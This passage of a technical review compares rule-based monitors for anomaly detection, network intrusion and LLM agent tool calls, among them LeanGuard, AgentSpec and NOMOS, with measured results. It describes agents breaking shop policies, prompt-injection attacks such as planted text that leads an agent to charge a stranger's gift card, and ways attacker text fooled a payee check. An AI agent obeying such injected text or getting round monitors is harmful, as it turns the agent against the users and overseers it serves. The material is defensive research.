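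Ji and colleagues compared their system with the detector from *SALAD* (2025), which learns how a product's parts are normally arranged and uses no written rules. The table gives two metrics, both out of 100. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous image a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies that are detected, and it depends on the threshold for raising an alarm.

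| Product | Learned detector, AUROC | Rules, AUROC | Learned detector, F1 | Rules, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast box | 92.3 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 98.8 |
| Juice bottle | 99.8 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 96.0 |
| Pushpins | 100.0 | 98.9 | 75.2 | 96.2 |
| Screw bag | 94.0 | 98.9 | 84.7 | 93.5 |
| Splicing connectors | 96.1 | 98.0 | 88.8 | 88.1 |
| Average | 96.4 | 98.2 | 86.5 | 94.5 |

The rules did better on average, especially on the breakfast box and the screw bag, but the eight-point gap in F1 exaggerates their advantage. On the pushpins, the learned detector scored practically every anomalous image higher than every normal one, so a well-chosen threshold would have separated them almost perfectly. Its F1 of 75.2 there is consistent with a threshold that was too low, with about 60 false alarms on the 138 normal images and no missed anomalies. With a perfect threshold for the pushpins alone, its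 average F1 would have been 91.4.

Rules may make the threshold easier to choose, because a correct product often has no deviations and scores zero. But the choice can still go wrong. Ji and colleagues also tested their system on VID-AD, a dataset that shows the same scenes with changes in background, lighting and image quality. There, 11.4% of normal images raised an alarm, compared with 1.4% on MVTec LOCO. They had only ten normal images to set each VID-AD threshold, so they used the highest of the ten scores. By chance alone, a new normal image could score above all ten up to about 9% of the time.

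The results also depend heavily on the measurements. When the program used lengths that the labelling network had predicted directly, its AUROC on the screw bag was 85.0. With the same rules and lengths from the separate reader, it was 98.9. The average over all five products rose from 95.4 to 98.2, compared with 96.4 for the learned detector. In a VID-AD image of two tapes, the program first measured the ratio of their lengths as 2.05, within the allowed range of 1.86 to 2.08. A more careful measurement gave 0.98, which is outside the range and revealed the anomaly.

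To reach this accuracy, Ji and colleagues used 1,330 normal images from MVTec LOCO with annotated parts, whereas the learned detector needs only unannotated normal images. They also looked at the public test images while developing the system, which may have raised its scores. They did not test the system without its rules, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the annotations.

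Language models can take over some of the preparation. *LogicQA* (Kwon, Moon and colleagues, 2025) automatically generates a checklist of questions, which a vision-language model answers for each image. It needs a few normal images but no training or annotation, and reached an AUROC of 87.6 on MVTec LOCO. In *LogicAD* (Jin, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model describes the image in words and a logic program checks the description, with an AUROC of 86.0. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes LogiCode, in which experts state the rules and a language model writes the code that checks them. LogicQA and LogicAD take much less work to set up than a network trained on annotated parts, but their published scores are about ten points lower.

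### Cars that flicker

A program can check whether a model's outputs for successive frames of a traffic video agree with one another, even though nobody can list the correct contents of each frame. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) adapts assertions for this purpose. Programmers have long used assertions to state what should always be true at a given point in their code, such as that an account balance is a number. A model assertion is a short function that examines a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an error seems to be, where zero means no alarm.

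Suppose a detector finds a car in one frame, nothing in the next, and a car in the same place in the third. The program matches the detections across frames and gives them one identifier. If the identifier disappears and returns within a set time, the program raises an alarm. It can also propose a correction by adding a car to the middle frame at the average of its positions in the frames before and after.

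Kang and colleagues wrote six checks, none longer than 60 lines of code. For each check, they examined 50 random alarms to see whether the model had really made an error.

| Check | Raises an alarm when | Model errors in 50 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | a vehicle disappears and quickly returns | 48 |
| Appear | a vehicle appears only for a moment | 44 |
| Multibox | three detected vehicles overlap heavily | 50 |
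| Agree | LiDAR detects a vehicle that the camera does not | 49 |
| ECG | a heart rhythm's label changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 50 |
| News | a face changes name, gender or hair colour within one scene | 50 |

The flicker and appear checks raised eight false alarms, all because the monitor matched detections incorrectly.

These figures come from real model outputs, so they directly measure the share of alarms that are right, which Gilpin's tests could not do because half their cases were wrong. But the models made many errors, and with a better model a larger share of the alarms would probably be false. The vehicle detector had learned from still images but was run on nighttime street video, and the researchers who supplied the news footage already knew the footage was problematic. Kang and colleagues also did not measure how many errors the checks missed.

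Some of the errors they found had confidence scores higher than those of 94% of the model's detections. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence detections would have missed them.

Kang and colleagues then used the alarms for training in two ways. In the first, people labelled some of the flagged frames and the network learned from them. After each round, the program took more frames from the checks whose alarms had fallen the most, but it still drew a quarter of the frames evenly from all checks. On the street video, this method reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than choosing frames at random or choosing those the model was least sure of.

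The other method trained the network on the program's corrections, with no human labels. Kang and colleagues used 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker alarm, and raised the detector's average precision on the street video from 34.4 to 49.9. On driving data, where the program copied vehicles from the LiDAR detections to the camera images, average precision rose from 10.6 to 14.1. For heart rhythms, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.1%. These results are compared with the networks before any extra training, so some of the gain may come from further training on similar data and not from the corrections.

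Someone has to notice a kind of error before writing a check for it. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that avoids this by using existing labelled data to learn what typical objects look like, then ranking new labels by how badly they fit. The system found errors in driving data with up to twice the precision of the earlier hand-written checks, but like other statistical detectors, it may also flag correct labels on unusual objects.

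### Attacks on a network

In *DeepWeave*, Saad, Bardhi and colleagues (2026) tested the same neural network with and without rules, a comparison that the factory study lacks. Their system looks for attacks, such as SYN floods, in computer network traffic. To open a connection, a computer sends a request called a SYN, receives a reply and confirms it. In a SYN flood, the attacker sends huge numbers of requests and never completes the exchange, which ties up the server.

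The rule for a SYN flood has two conditions, an unusually high rate of requests and many incomplete exchanges. The program sets the threshold for "unusually high" from normal traffic on the network it protects. Near the threshold, a condition can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The neural network separately estimates the probability of each kind of attack, and a logic program combines these probabilities with the results of the rules.

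Saad and colleagues generated the rules from labelled traffic, and people then removed any that relied on quirks of the recordings. A rule counts as "sufficient" if at least 90% of its alarms are right and it flags no more than 1.5% of normal traffic. A weaker "helper" rule can support the network's prediction but cannot identify an attack alone. The researchers tried several policies for combining the rules with the network. The table shows results for single packets after training on 50 or 5,000 labelled packets for each kind of attack. F1 is averaged over the kinds of traffic and ranges from 0 to 1.

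| System | What an alarm requires | F1, 50 packets | Normal traffic flagged, 50 packets | F1, 5,000 packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | network | 0.632 | 7.5% | 0.863 |
| Rules alone | rules | 0.725 | 4.6% | 0.857 |
| Guarded | network and a matching rule | 0.924 | 0.8% | 0.916 |
| Anchored | a sufficient rule, or network and helper rules | 0.977 | 0.1% | 0.985 |
| Deferred | network, with rules only if it is unsure | 0.951 | 0.7% | 0.974 |
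| Safety Net | network or a rule | 0.876 | 3.0% | 0.878 |

With 50 packets for each kind of attack, all four combinations did better than the network or the rules alone. In a million normal packets, the network alone would raise about 75,000 false alarms and Anchored about 1,000.

The label "50 packets" is a little misleading, because Saad and colleagues generated the rules from a larger pool of historical data that the network did not learn from. They acknowledge that the two did not have equal information. The rules also matter less with more training data. Without the rules, a random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees) scored 0.884 with 50 packets and 0.995 with 5,000.

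Rules can also make a good network worse. In a version that used both single packets and whole connections, the network alone, trained on 5,000 examples per attack, scored 0.970 and flagged 0.2% of normal traffic. Anchored scored 0.828 and flagged 9.6%. This may be because each sufficient rule can flag up to 1.5% of normal traffic, so several together can flag much more. Guarded, which never lets a rule raise an alarm alone, scored 0.971 and flagged 0.2%.

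Deferred did well on single packets, but on whole connections with 50 examples per attack it scored 0.593, about the same as the network alone (0.595), while Guarded scored 0.849. A policy that uses rules only when the network is unsure can't correct the network's confident errors, and Kang and colleagues found such errors in video. The same problem could affect the version of Kimbrell's driving system that runs its rules only on uncertain frames.

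Network rules are easy to state partly because computers everywhere open connections in the same way. Saad and colleagues moved their system from an office network to one of household and industrial devices, keeping the rules and resetting the thresholds. Before any training on labelled attacks from the new network, it did 14% better than the neural network alone. Some of the rules are also hard to evade. When they simulated attackers who delayed and padded their messages, the neural network's F1 fell to 0.478, while Guarded scored 0.748 and the rules alone scored 0.761. An attacker can easily change the timing of a message, but not its port or protocol flags if the attack depends on them.

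### When no rule applies

Bergmann warns that hand-written inspection criteria may miss anomalies that nobody anticipated. In one VID-AD image that Ji and colleagues tested, the cookies were arranged anomalously. Their program found the required two yellow cookies, one black cookie, one square dish and one round dish, and the image passed all nine checks. Across all the cookie images, the rules had an AUROC of 86.6, compared with 98.1 for a detector that learns the normal properties of a scene's parts.

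Ji and colleagues also excluded the images with structural anomalies from their test. A rule that counts pushpins would miss a bent one, so a factory would need an ordinary detector as well. Model assertions have a similar gap. An assertion that checks whether labels flicker between frames would miss a mailbox that the network labels as a pedestrian in every frame.

In the network system, an attack that matches no rule raises no alarm under the Guarded or Anchored policy, even if the neural network detects it with high confidence. The Safety Net policy would raise an alarm, but it also flags more normal traffic. The published scores do not show how often attacks would be missed for lack of a matching rule, because Saad and colleagues generated rules from examples of every kind of attack in the test.

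*Cerberus* (2025) detects anomalies in surveillance video by learning what is normal for each scene. A vision-language model describes what people do in normal footage and summarises the descriptions as rules. The system then flags behaviour that breaks these rules, so nobody has to list the possible anomalies. However, it may also flag harmless behaviour that doesn't appear in the normal footage.

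*From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for monitoring bank transactions in which people decide which unusual events deserve a rule. This suits fraud because new schemes keep appearing, so a list of rules is never complete. The system checks each transaction against a database of rules for known fraud, and a statistical detector separately flags transactions unlike the rest. The system groups similar flagged transactions, and an analyst judges whether a group is fraud or something innocent, such as Christmas shopping. If it is fraud, the system generates candidate rules that cover the group and as few other transactions as possible. The analyst edits one and adds it to the database, so the system can then catch the same scheme automatically.

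This approach does little to protect the first victims of a new scheme, because the analyst needs a group of similar cases before writing a rule. Ding and colleagues tried the system with three fraud analysts in three case studies. The studies show that analysts can use the system, but they don't measure how much more fraud a bank would catch.

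## How do symbolic monitors check LLM agents?

To issue a refund, a language model outputs a tool call, and an ordinary program reads the call and runs the operation. A monitor can intercept each call before the program runs it, check it against written rules, and either pass it on or return a denial to the agent.

Checking a tool call is easier than checking a camera's output, because the call is already symbolic and many of the facts the rules need are in a company's database. The monitor can also stop an error, whereas Gilpin's could only report one.

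*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind. Its policies are programs in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that their checker applies a policy correctly, and they tested it on running agents.

### Evidence the agent cannot supply

LeanGuard treats a tool call as a request and ignores anything the agent says in support of it, such as a claim that the customer has agreed. It takes its facts from a snapshot of the company's database and a journal of earlier events, including which records the agent has read and which actions it has taken. It also does not count text inside a tool's output as evidence, since an outsider may have written it.

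To get a customer's approval, the monitor prepares a proposal that shows the exact action, and the customer confirms it on a separate screen. The confirmation covers only that action with those details, so a customer who approves swapping a blue shirt for a red one has not approved swapping it for a coat. The confirmation can be used only once, and it becomes invalid if the relevant records change.

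In the main example from Sankar and colleagues, a customer of an online shop is exchanging an item for one with a different price. Planted text in a record misleads the agent, which proposes to charge the difference to a stranger's gift card without asking the customer. The table shows how the shop's main rules apply to this call and then to the corrected call.

| Requirement | Where the fact comes from | First call | Corrected call |
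|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has logged in | journal | met | met |
| The order belongs to the customer | database | met | met |
| The agent has read the order's status | journal | met | met |
| The order has arrived | database | met | met |
| The agent has not already exchanged this order | journal | met | met |
| The payment method is on the account | database | not met | met |
| The customer confirmed this exact exchange | confirmation record | not met | met |

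The monitor denies the first call and returns the names of the two failed rules, with a hint to ask the customer to confirm. The agent asks, and once the customer confirms, it sends a new call that uses a payment method on the account. The monitor allows this call.

Before the tool runs, the monitor writes a reservation in its journal. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the exchange went through, the reservation stays and the monitor denies a second attempt.

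The program in this example checks whether the gift card is on the account. This requires no common sense, and the program has no representation of what a gift card is or why charging a stranger's would be wrong.

### The decision rule

A LeanGuard policy contains permits, which place an action in an authorised class; requirements, which add a condition that the action must meet; and prohibitions, which block the action outright. The monitor combines the rules that apply to a call.

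```
allow  ⇔    (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ ...)      at least one permit holds
         ∧  (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ ...)      every requirement holds
         ∧  ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ ...)     no prohibition holds
         ∧  no evaluation error
```

The monitor denies every call to a tool that no permit covers, so an author who forgets to write a permit for a tool blocks it. A broad permit cannot override a failed requirement or a prohibition.

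The last line handles missing data. Suppose a prohibition blocks refunds on frozen accounts, and the field that shows whether an account is frozen is empty. Under negation as failure, which the AUTO-DISCERN driving system uses, the program would treat the account as not frozen and allow the refund. LeanGuard distinguishes "false" from "could not evaluate" and denies the call in the second case. As a result, faults in the monitor's own software also block legitimate work. In one test, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of such faults, apparently in how the software handled the precision of prices.

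### Rules about the past

Several of the shop's rules concern what happened earlier. Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators, and LeanGuard has three of them. The definitions below follow LeanGuard and *Reelay* (2026), which describes a general tool for monitoring rules of this type.

| Operator | Holds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| previous | the condition held at the event just before | the agent's last step with this order was to read it |
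| once | the condition held at some earlier event | the customer has logged in |
| since | one condition has held at every event since another one occurred | nobody has changed the order since the customer confirmed |

A rule can limit an operator to a period of time, such as the last ten minutes when checking for a confirmation. It can also limit the operator to events that concern the same customer, conversation or order. Otherwise, "the last step" might refer to a step involving a different order that the agent looked at in between.

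These operators are cheap to monitor, even in a long conversation, because a program can update them from one step to the next.

```
once(q) now       =   q now   or   once(q) one step ago
since(p, q) now   =   q now   or   (p now  and  since(p, q) one step ago)
```

*Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) explains that a monitor can evaluate an operator without a time limit using only the current input and the state from the previous step. If the operator has a time limit, the monitor must also track when the relevant events happened.

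Other designs represent history differently. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes whole sequences of tool calls, and the monitor allows a call only if the history with that call added is the start of a permitted sequence. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision into a query for a logic solver.

Rules about the past cannot require the agent to do something later. If a company requires a confirmation message after every refund, no single call breaks the rule, because the agent might still send the message. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor, ContrAgent, that keeps a list of such duties. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any that are still open and records a violation if the agent does not act. If a rule requires a particular tool call as the next step, ContrAgent rejects every other call until the agent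 makes it.

### What the proof covers

A checker can have bugs, such as mishandling a time limit or counting missing data as approval. To rule these out, Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of what each rule means and proved that the running code agrees with it. The proof covers every possible history, which testing cannot do, and the complete decision rule, including how it handles errors. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so they add no delay to individual calls.

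The agent cannot cause a change that the policy forbids as long as the records are true and every consequential call goes through the monitor. If the database lists a lost parcel as delivered, the monitor may allow a return that it should deny. The guarantee also does not cover anything the agent does through another route to the database, such as an unmonitored command line.

The proof also doesn't show that the policy is right. Gilpin's thesis printed a pedestrian rule with its outcomes swapped, and a proved checker would have enforced that rule as printed. LeanGuard's policies for the main test contain 45 rules in 583 lines of code, which people reviewed by hand. They cover only the parts of the written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce.

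### Thirty-three forbidden calls

For that test, Sankar and colleagues used a benchmark from *τ²-Bench* (2025), in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company and must follow a written policy. They ran five small Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. The smaller ones could run on a phone or laptop. Each model did every task without a monitor, with a monitor that only reported that a call had not gone through, and with one that gave reasons.

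| | No monitor | Bare denials | Denials with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations that an LLM judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the monitor runs only the calls that its policy allows. They confirm that the software worked and that no call bypassed it. The more informative number is 33, the number of calls there were to prevent, which occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations (2%). Most of these calls either came too early, such as making a change before identifying the customer, or did not fit the current state of an order or account.

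The true number is probably much higher than 33, because Sankar and colleagues found those cases by replaying the conversations afterwards, and a replay cannot show whether the customer would have confirmed an action. When the monitor was running, 338 of the calls it stopped were changes that the customer had not confirmed. That figure covers two sets of conversations and includes repeated attempts, but it suggests that missing consent was more common than the problems the replay could detect.

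Many of the other stopped calls were harmless. In 534 cases, the agent tried to use a tool it did not have. Nearly all of these were phone-company agents calling functions on the customer's own phone, such as the switch for airplane mode, when they should have asked the customer to do it. Without a monitor, none of the agents' invalid calls took effect.

How often agents break rules also depends on which rules one counts. Xiao and colleagues checked recordings of a larger model, Claude 3.7, on the same benchmark. Between 97% and 99% of its successful runs broke a rule, because the model messaged the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid.

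### The cost in completed tasks

With bare denials, the agents completed 3.8 percentage points fewer tasks, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. When the denials came with reasons, the drop was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. This smaller average drop does not show that monitoring with reasons is harmless, because the effect differed between domains. Success fell by 7.9 points in the shop and rose by about 2.5 points in the other two. In four runs of one model on the benchmark's official test tasks, average success in the shop fell from 86.9% to 75.0% with monitoring.

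Part of that loss may come from a rule that limits how often an agent can modify an order. The rule is stricter than the shop's own policy, and it stopped 158 calls. Some customers presumably wanted a second change that the shop would have allowed.

The LLM judge in the table is the largest of the five models, so it also graded its own conversations. It flagged 182 calls that the monitor had admitted. For 71 of them, the monitor had a record of the customer's consent, but the judge read the conversation and disagreed that the customer had consented. The judge was sometimes right, because the experiments used another language model in place of the confirmation screen, and that model made mistakes such as recording an approval without the customer's spending limit. The proof assumes that consent records are correct, so it does not cover these errors. The judge also wrongly objected 18 times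 when the agent switched on roaming, because it had not seen the record that the phone was abroad.

Sankar and colleagues also tried two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent. Forbidden calls took effect in 1.6% of conversations with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, compared with 2.0% without any monitor. Both differences could be due to chance. The comparison favours LeanGuard because the measure is agreement with LeanGuard's own rules.

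Xiao and colleagues compared methods more fairly, using a benchmark that includes its own rules and labels for which tasks the rules permit. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| LLM judge checks every call | 24% | 98% |
| Symbolic monitor | 90% | 98% |

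The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as the symbolic monitor, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. With more than ten rules in force, even an agent that simply had the policy in its instructions completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a current one would probably handle a long policy better, both as an agent and as a judge. The benchmark also supplies its policies as exact logical conditions, which is the best case for a symbolic monitor, because real policies are documents that someone has to translate into that form.

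### Recovering from a denial

An agent that is denied without a reason often sends the same call again. One of the Qwen models made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions when the monitor gave no reasons, and 144 attempts at 104 actions when it did. Across all five models, agents later completed 48 denied actions properly when the monitor gave reasons, up from 34. They did this by, for example, looking up the customer first. Those 48 were only 9% of the denied actions, though many of the others should have stayed denied.

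Sankar and colleagues also tried using Lean to correct denied calls. Their search program tries up to 32 small changes to a call's details, in order of preference, and returns the first version it can prove the policy allows. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, the program can change the 70 to 40.

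Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to wrong details that an edit might fix. The program found a proved correction for 88 of these, usually in about two milliseconds. Of these corrections, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

The program ran on recordings after the conversations had ended, so no agent has yet used its corrections. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the program's corrections were often right, but agents that correct themselves may also be better at the rest of the task.

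A proof that the policy allows a correction does not prove that the customer wants it. One customer in *τ²-Bench* will cancel an order only if the refund goes to a gift card. A correction that sends the refund to the original payment method could satisfy the policy but go against the customer's wishes. The program has a separate condition for which edits preserve the user's intent, but a person has to write it and would need to include preferences like this one.

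### An agent that may only read

A second experiment used DTap, a benchmark of ordinary tasks and attacks, to test whether LeanGuard protects agents from people who try to turn them against their users. In direct attacks, the attacker gives the agent harmful instructions. In indirect attacks, the instructions are in material that the agent reads.

The monitor cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect ones from 22.3% to 3.8%. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. The table shows six of the seven domains and omits file management, which had no direct attacks.

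| Domain | Ordinary tasks, no monitor | Ordinary tasks, monitor | Direct attacks, no monitor | Direct attacks, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0% | 55.0% | 0% |

The monitor caused agents to fail some ordinary tasks because of the permissions that the researchers chose. They let the agents read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything, so an agent could look up flights but not book one. In 1,918 runs, an agent completed an ordinary task without the monitor but failed it with the monitor. In 94% of these runs, the first thing the monitor blocked was a change that the agent had no authority to make. About half of the 1,918 runs involved medical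 tasks in which the agent could not register the patient.

The 0% attack rates in travel and finance are therefore weak evidence, because an agent that cannot make payments cannot be tricked into making one. Telecom is more informative, because its ordinary tasks rarely require changes and the agents lost nothing there. But it leaves out the hardest case, in which an ordinary task and an attack require the same kind of change and the monitor has to tell them apart. Testing that would require agents with some permission to make changes.

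In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had not allowed any changes. The harm came from what the agent told the user, such as a wrong bill amount. LeanGuard checks tool calls but not the agent's messages.

### Rules that ask a person

LeanGuard denies any action its policy does not permit. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language with the opposite default, in which an action goes ahead unless a rule intervenes. Each rule specifies an event, a condition to check and a response. The main example is an agent that can transfer money.

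```
trigger   a transfer
check     the recipient is not a family member
enforce   ask the user
```

If a user tells the agent to send $100 to Bob, a rule lets the transfer go through when the recipient is the user's son, but makes the agent stop and ask when it has picked a colleague who is also called Bob. A rule can also end the task, carry out a set action, or tell the language model to reconsider. A rule that tells the model to reconsider is no longer purely symbolic, because it brings a model back into the decision.

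The software runs inside LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and can intervene before an action, after the action returns a result, or when the agent finishes. Checking a condition took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' tasks took about 10 to 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues report that their rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe code. In their published counts, an agent tried to run 422 programs after receiving risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the risk. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. That share would be higher in ordinary use, where not every program comes from a risky instruction.

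They also tested the rules on a household robot. The rules stopped every dangerous task, and the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The perfect score is less surprising because the researchers had descriptions of the same dangers when they wrote the rules.

One of the robot's rules, which comes close to common sense, stops it from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This rule alone prevented 96 of the dangerous tasks. Gilpin's monitor would have looked for such facts in a public knowledge base, but here a person wrote the list by hand. This avoids errors like the walking hamburger, but the list covers only the objects that person thought of. If saucepans are missing, the rule will stop the robot from filling one.

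### What the recordings left out

Researchers can also test rules without running an agent by replaying recordings of earlier runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules. MonPoly's rules can contain variables, so one rule can require that any transfer to a payee come after an approval of that payee.

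Kekatos and colleagues began with five general rules. Each requires earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one collection of recorded runs, AgentDojo, and 71.8% in another, STAC. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs. With that many false alarms, the researchers consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions.

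Much of this is due to the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start, and cannot approve anything later. A rule that requires approval therefore fires on every risky action, whether or not the user wanted it. Checking for a list of suspicious words would have produced the same verdicts. Only 6 of the 483 STAC recordings contain an approval. Neither collection includes the time of each event or a structured record of what the agent's actions changed.

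Where the recordings did contain useful history, the rules became more precise. A general rule against unapproved transfers fired on 11 of 25 harmless banking runs, while a narrower rule, which fires only if the payee has never appeared in the account's records, fired on 6. However, the share of successful attacks detected also fell, from 79% to 70%. Across recordings from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs.

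That gain depends on a trustworthy history. In a further test, attacker-controlled text could make the monitor accept an unknown payee in 94% of the cases that the narrower rule had flagged. When the monitor counted only payees returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, the figure fell to zero, with no change in detection or false alarms. LeanGuard addresses the same weakness by not treating text in tool outputs as evidence.

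Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. Under one rule, a data export passes if the user consented 12 hours earlier and fails if they consented 48 hours earlier. MonPoly judged the cases correctly, so it can apply such rules, but the test doesn't measure how often they would catch a real problem.

τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that LeanGuard used, has better recordings. The customer answers the agent throughout the conversation, and 52.5% of the recordings contain an explicit approval before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many the rules would detect. Measuring that would require recordings with both approvals and attacks.

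## Where do the rules come from, and who checks them?

A monitor applies a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. LeanGuard's proof, for example, does not cover the step where someone turns a company's written policy into code, so it would not catch a mistake made there.

### Ninety rules from a handbook

Gilpin wrote a script that flagged every sentence in the Massachusetts driving handbook containing "if", "then", "else" or "because". A parser turned those sentences into 221 candidate rules, which she checked by hand and cut to 90.

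She kept only about two in five, as expected with such crude keywords. A sentence like "Many drivers speed because they are late" would pass the filter without stating a rule. The script would also skip "Always yield to pedestrians in a crosswalk", which is a rule but contains none of the keywords. Missed rules are harder to notice than bad candidates because checking the candidates won't reveal them, so someone has to read the handbook.

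A correctly extracted rule may also be wrong for the car's location. Massachusetts allows drivers to turn right at a red light, but Gilpin notes that most intersections in greater Boston ban it. A monitor with only the state rule would approve illegal turns at those intersections.

### Facts from experts and volunteers

Common sense has no official handbook. The most ambitious attempt to write one is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its staff spent decades entering facts and rules by hand in formal logic. Gilpin notes that Cyc is known as the longest-lived AI project and covers basic concepts broadly, but that researchers have had serious difficulty using it to process language.

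She instead used ConceptNet, which gets much of its content from volunteers and existing resources such as online dictionaries. This costs far less than paying experts, but the links are less reliable. ConceptNet caused 14 errors in her caption test, with the monitor rejecting eight reasonable captions and accepting six absurd ones. Making the monitor stricter or looser overall would therefore have reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A monitor in use also has no labelled captions to reveal such errors, so a false link like the one behind the walking hamburger can go unnoticed.

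### When a repeated fault becomes a rule

A monitor can also learn rules from its own logs. Gilpin tried this with a small robot car that drove past sequences of cones. After each run, a rule-learning program processed the car's log. A normal run produced no new rule, but when an error recurred, the program wrote a rule for it and added it to the monitor's file. In one case the recurring error was red appearing after green, and the new rule accepted this order.

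The new rule was an improvement if the course really had a red cone after a green one, because the old rule was then too strict. But if the camera kept misreading a yellow cone as red, the new rule would hide the camera's fault, and the log could look the same in both cases. Under this method, a fault that occurs on every run comes to count as normal, although one that occurs only once still raises an alarm. This gives up one of the main advantages that Gilpin claimed for rules over statistical detectors.

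Some repeated violations do justify a new rule. Ambulances and fire engines regularly pass red lights, and a monitor should stop reporting them. The correct rule is that emergency vehicles may pass a red light when responding to a call, but a count of violations supports the rule "cars may pass red lights" just as well. Choosing between these rules requires knowing what the vehicles have in common and why it matters. In the fraud system and the network monitor described earlier, people make this judgement.

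### Compiling a written policy

A language model can recognise a rule without relying on keywords, but it makes other mistakes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often these mistakes occur. Their four-step compiler translated the airline and retail policies of *τ²-Bench*, the customer-service benchmark that LeanGuard used, into rules that block tool calls.

1. An ordinary program splits the policy into clauses.
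2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It chooses the condition from a fixed list and repeats the whole job five times.
3. A program checks every candidate for defects, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps the rules that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. The compiler writes these rules to a file, each with the policy sentence it came from.

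The fixed list has 34 conditions, such as "the reservation is in basic economy". For each condition, a person writes the code that evaluates it and records which details of a tool call it depends on and which tools can lift the block. The model only has to match sentences to conditions and tools.

Even so, many candidates could not have worked as written.

| Defect | Airline, 79 candidates | Retail, 53 candidates |
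|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool, and the program cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| The condition needs a detail that the tool call does not contain | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever lift the block | 5 | 0 |
| The agent needs the customer's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the very tool that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

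The last defect would have stopped the shop's agent completely. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation, but the model's rule blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools that identify customers. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two.

The program only compares lists of tools and details, so none of these checks requires understanding the policy. They still matter, because in a separate test with all checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that the compiler produced could not work.

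Using a stronger model did not remove the problem. Yu and colleagues ran the airline policy through a frontier model for $1.02. Six of its 91 candidate rules depended on details that the tool calls lacked, and one finished rule would have blocked all 14 airline tools permanently. The checks also examine rules one at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other's tools.

### Rules that work and are still wrong

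A rule can pass all these checks and still contradict the policy. For example, a phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

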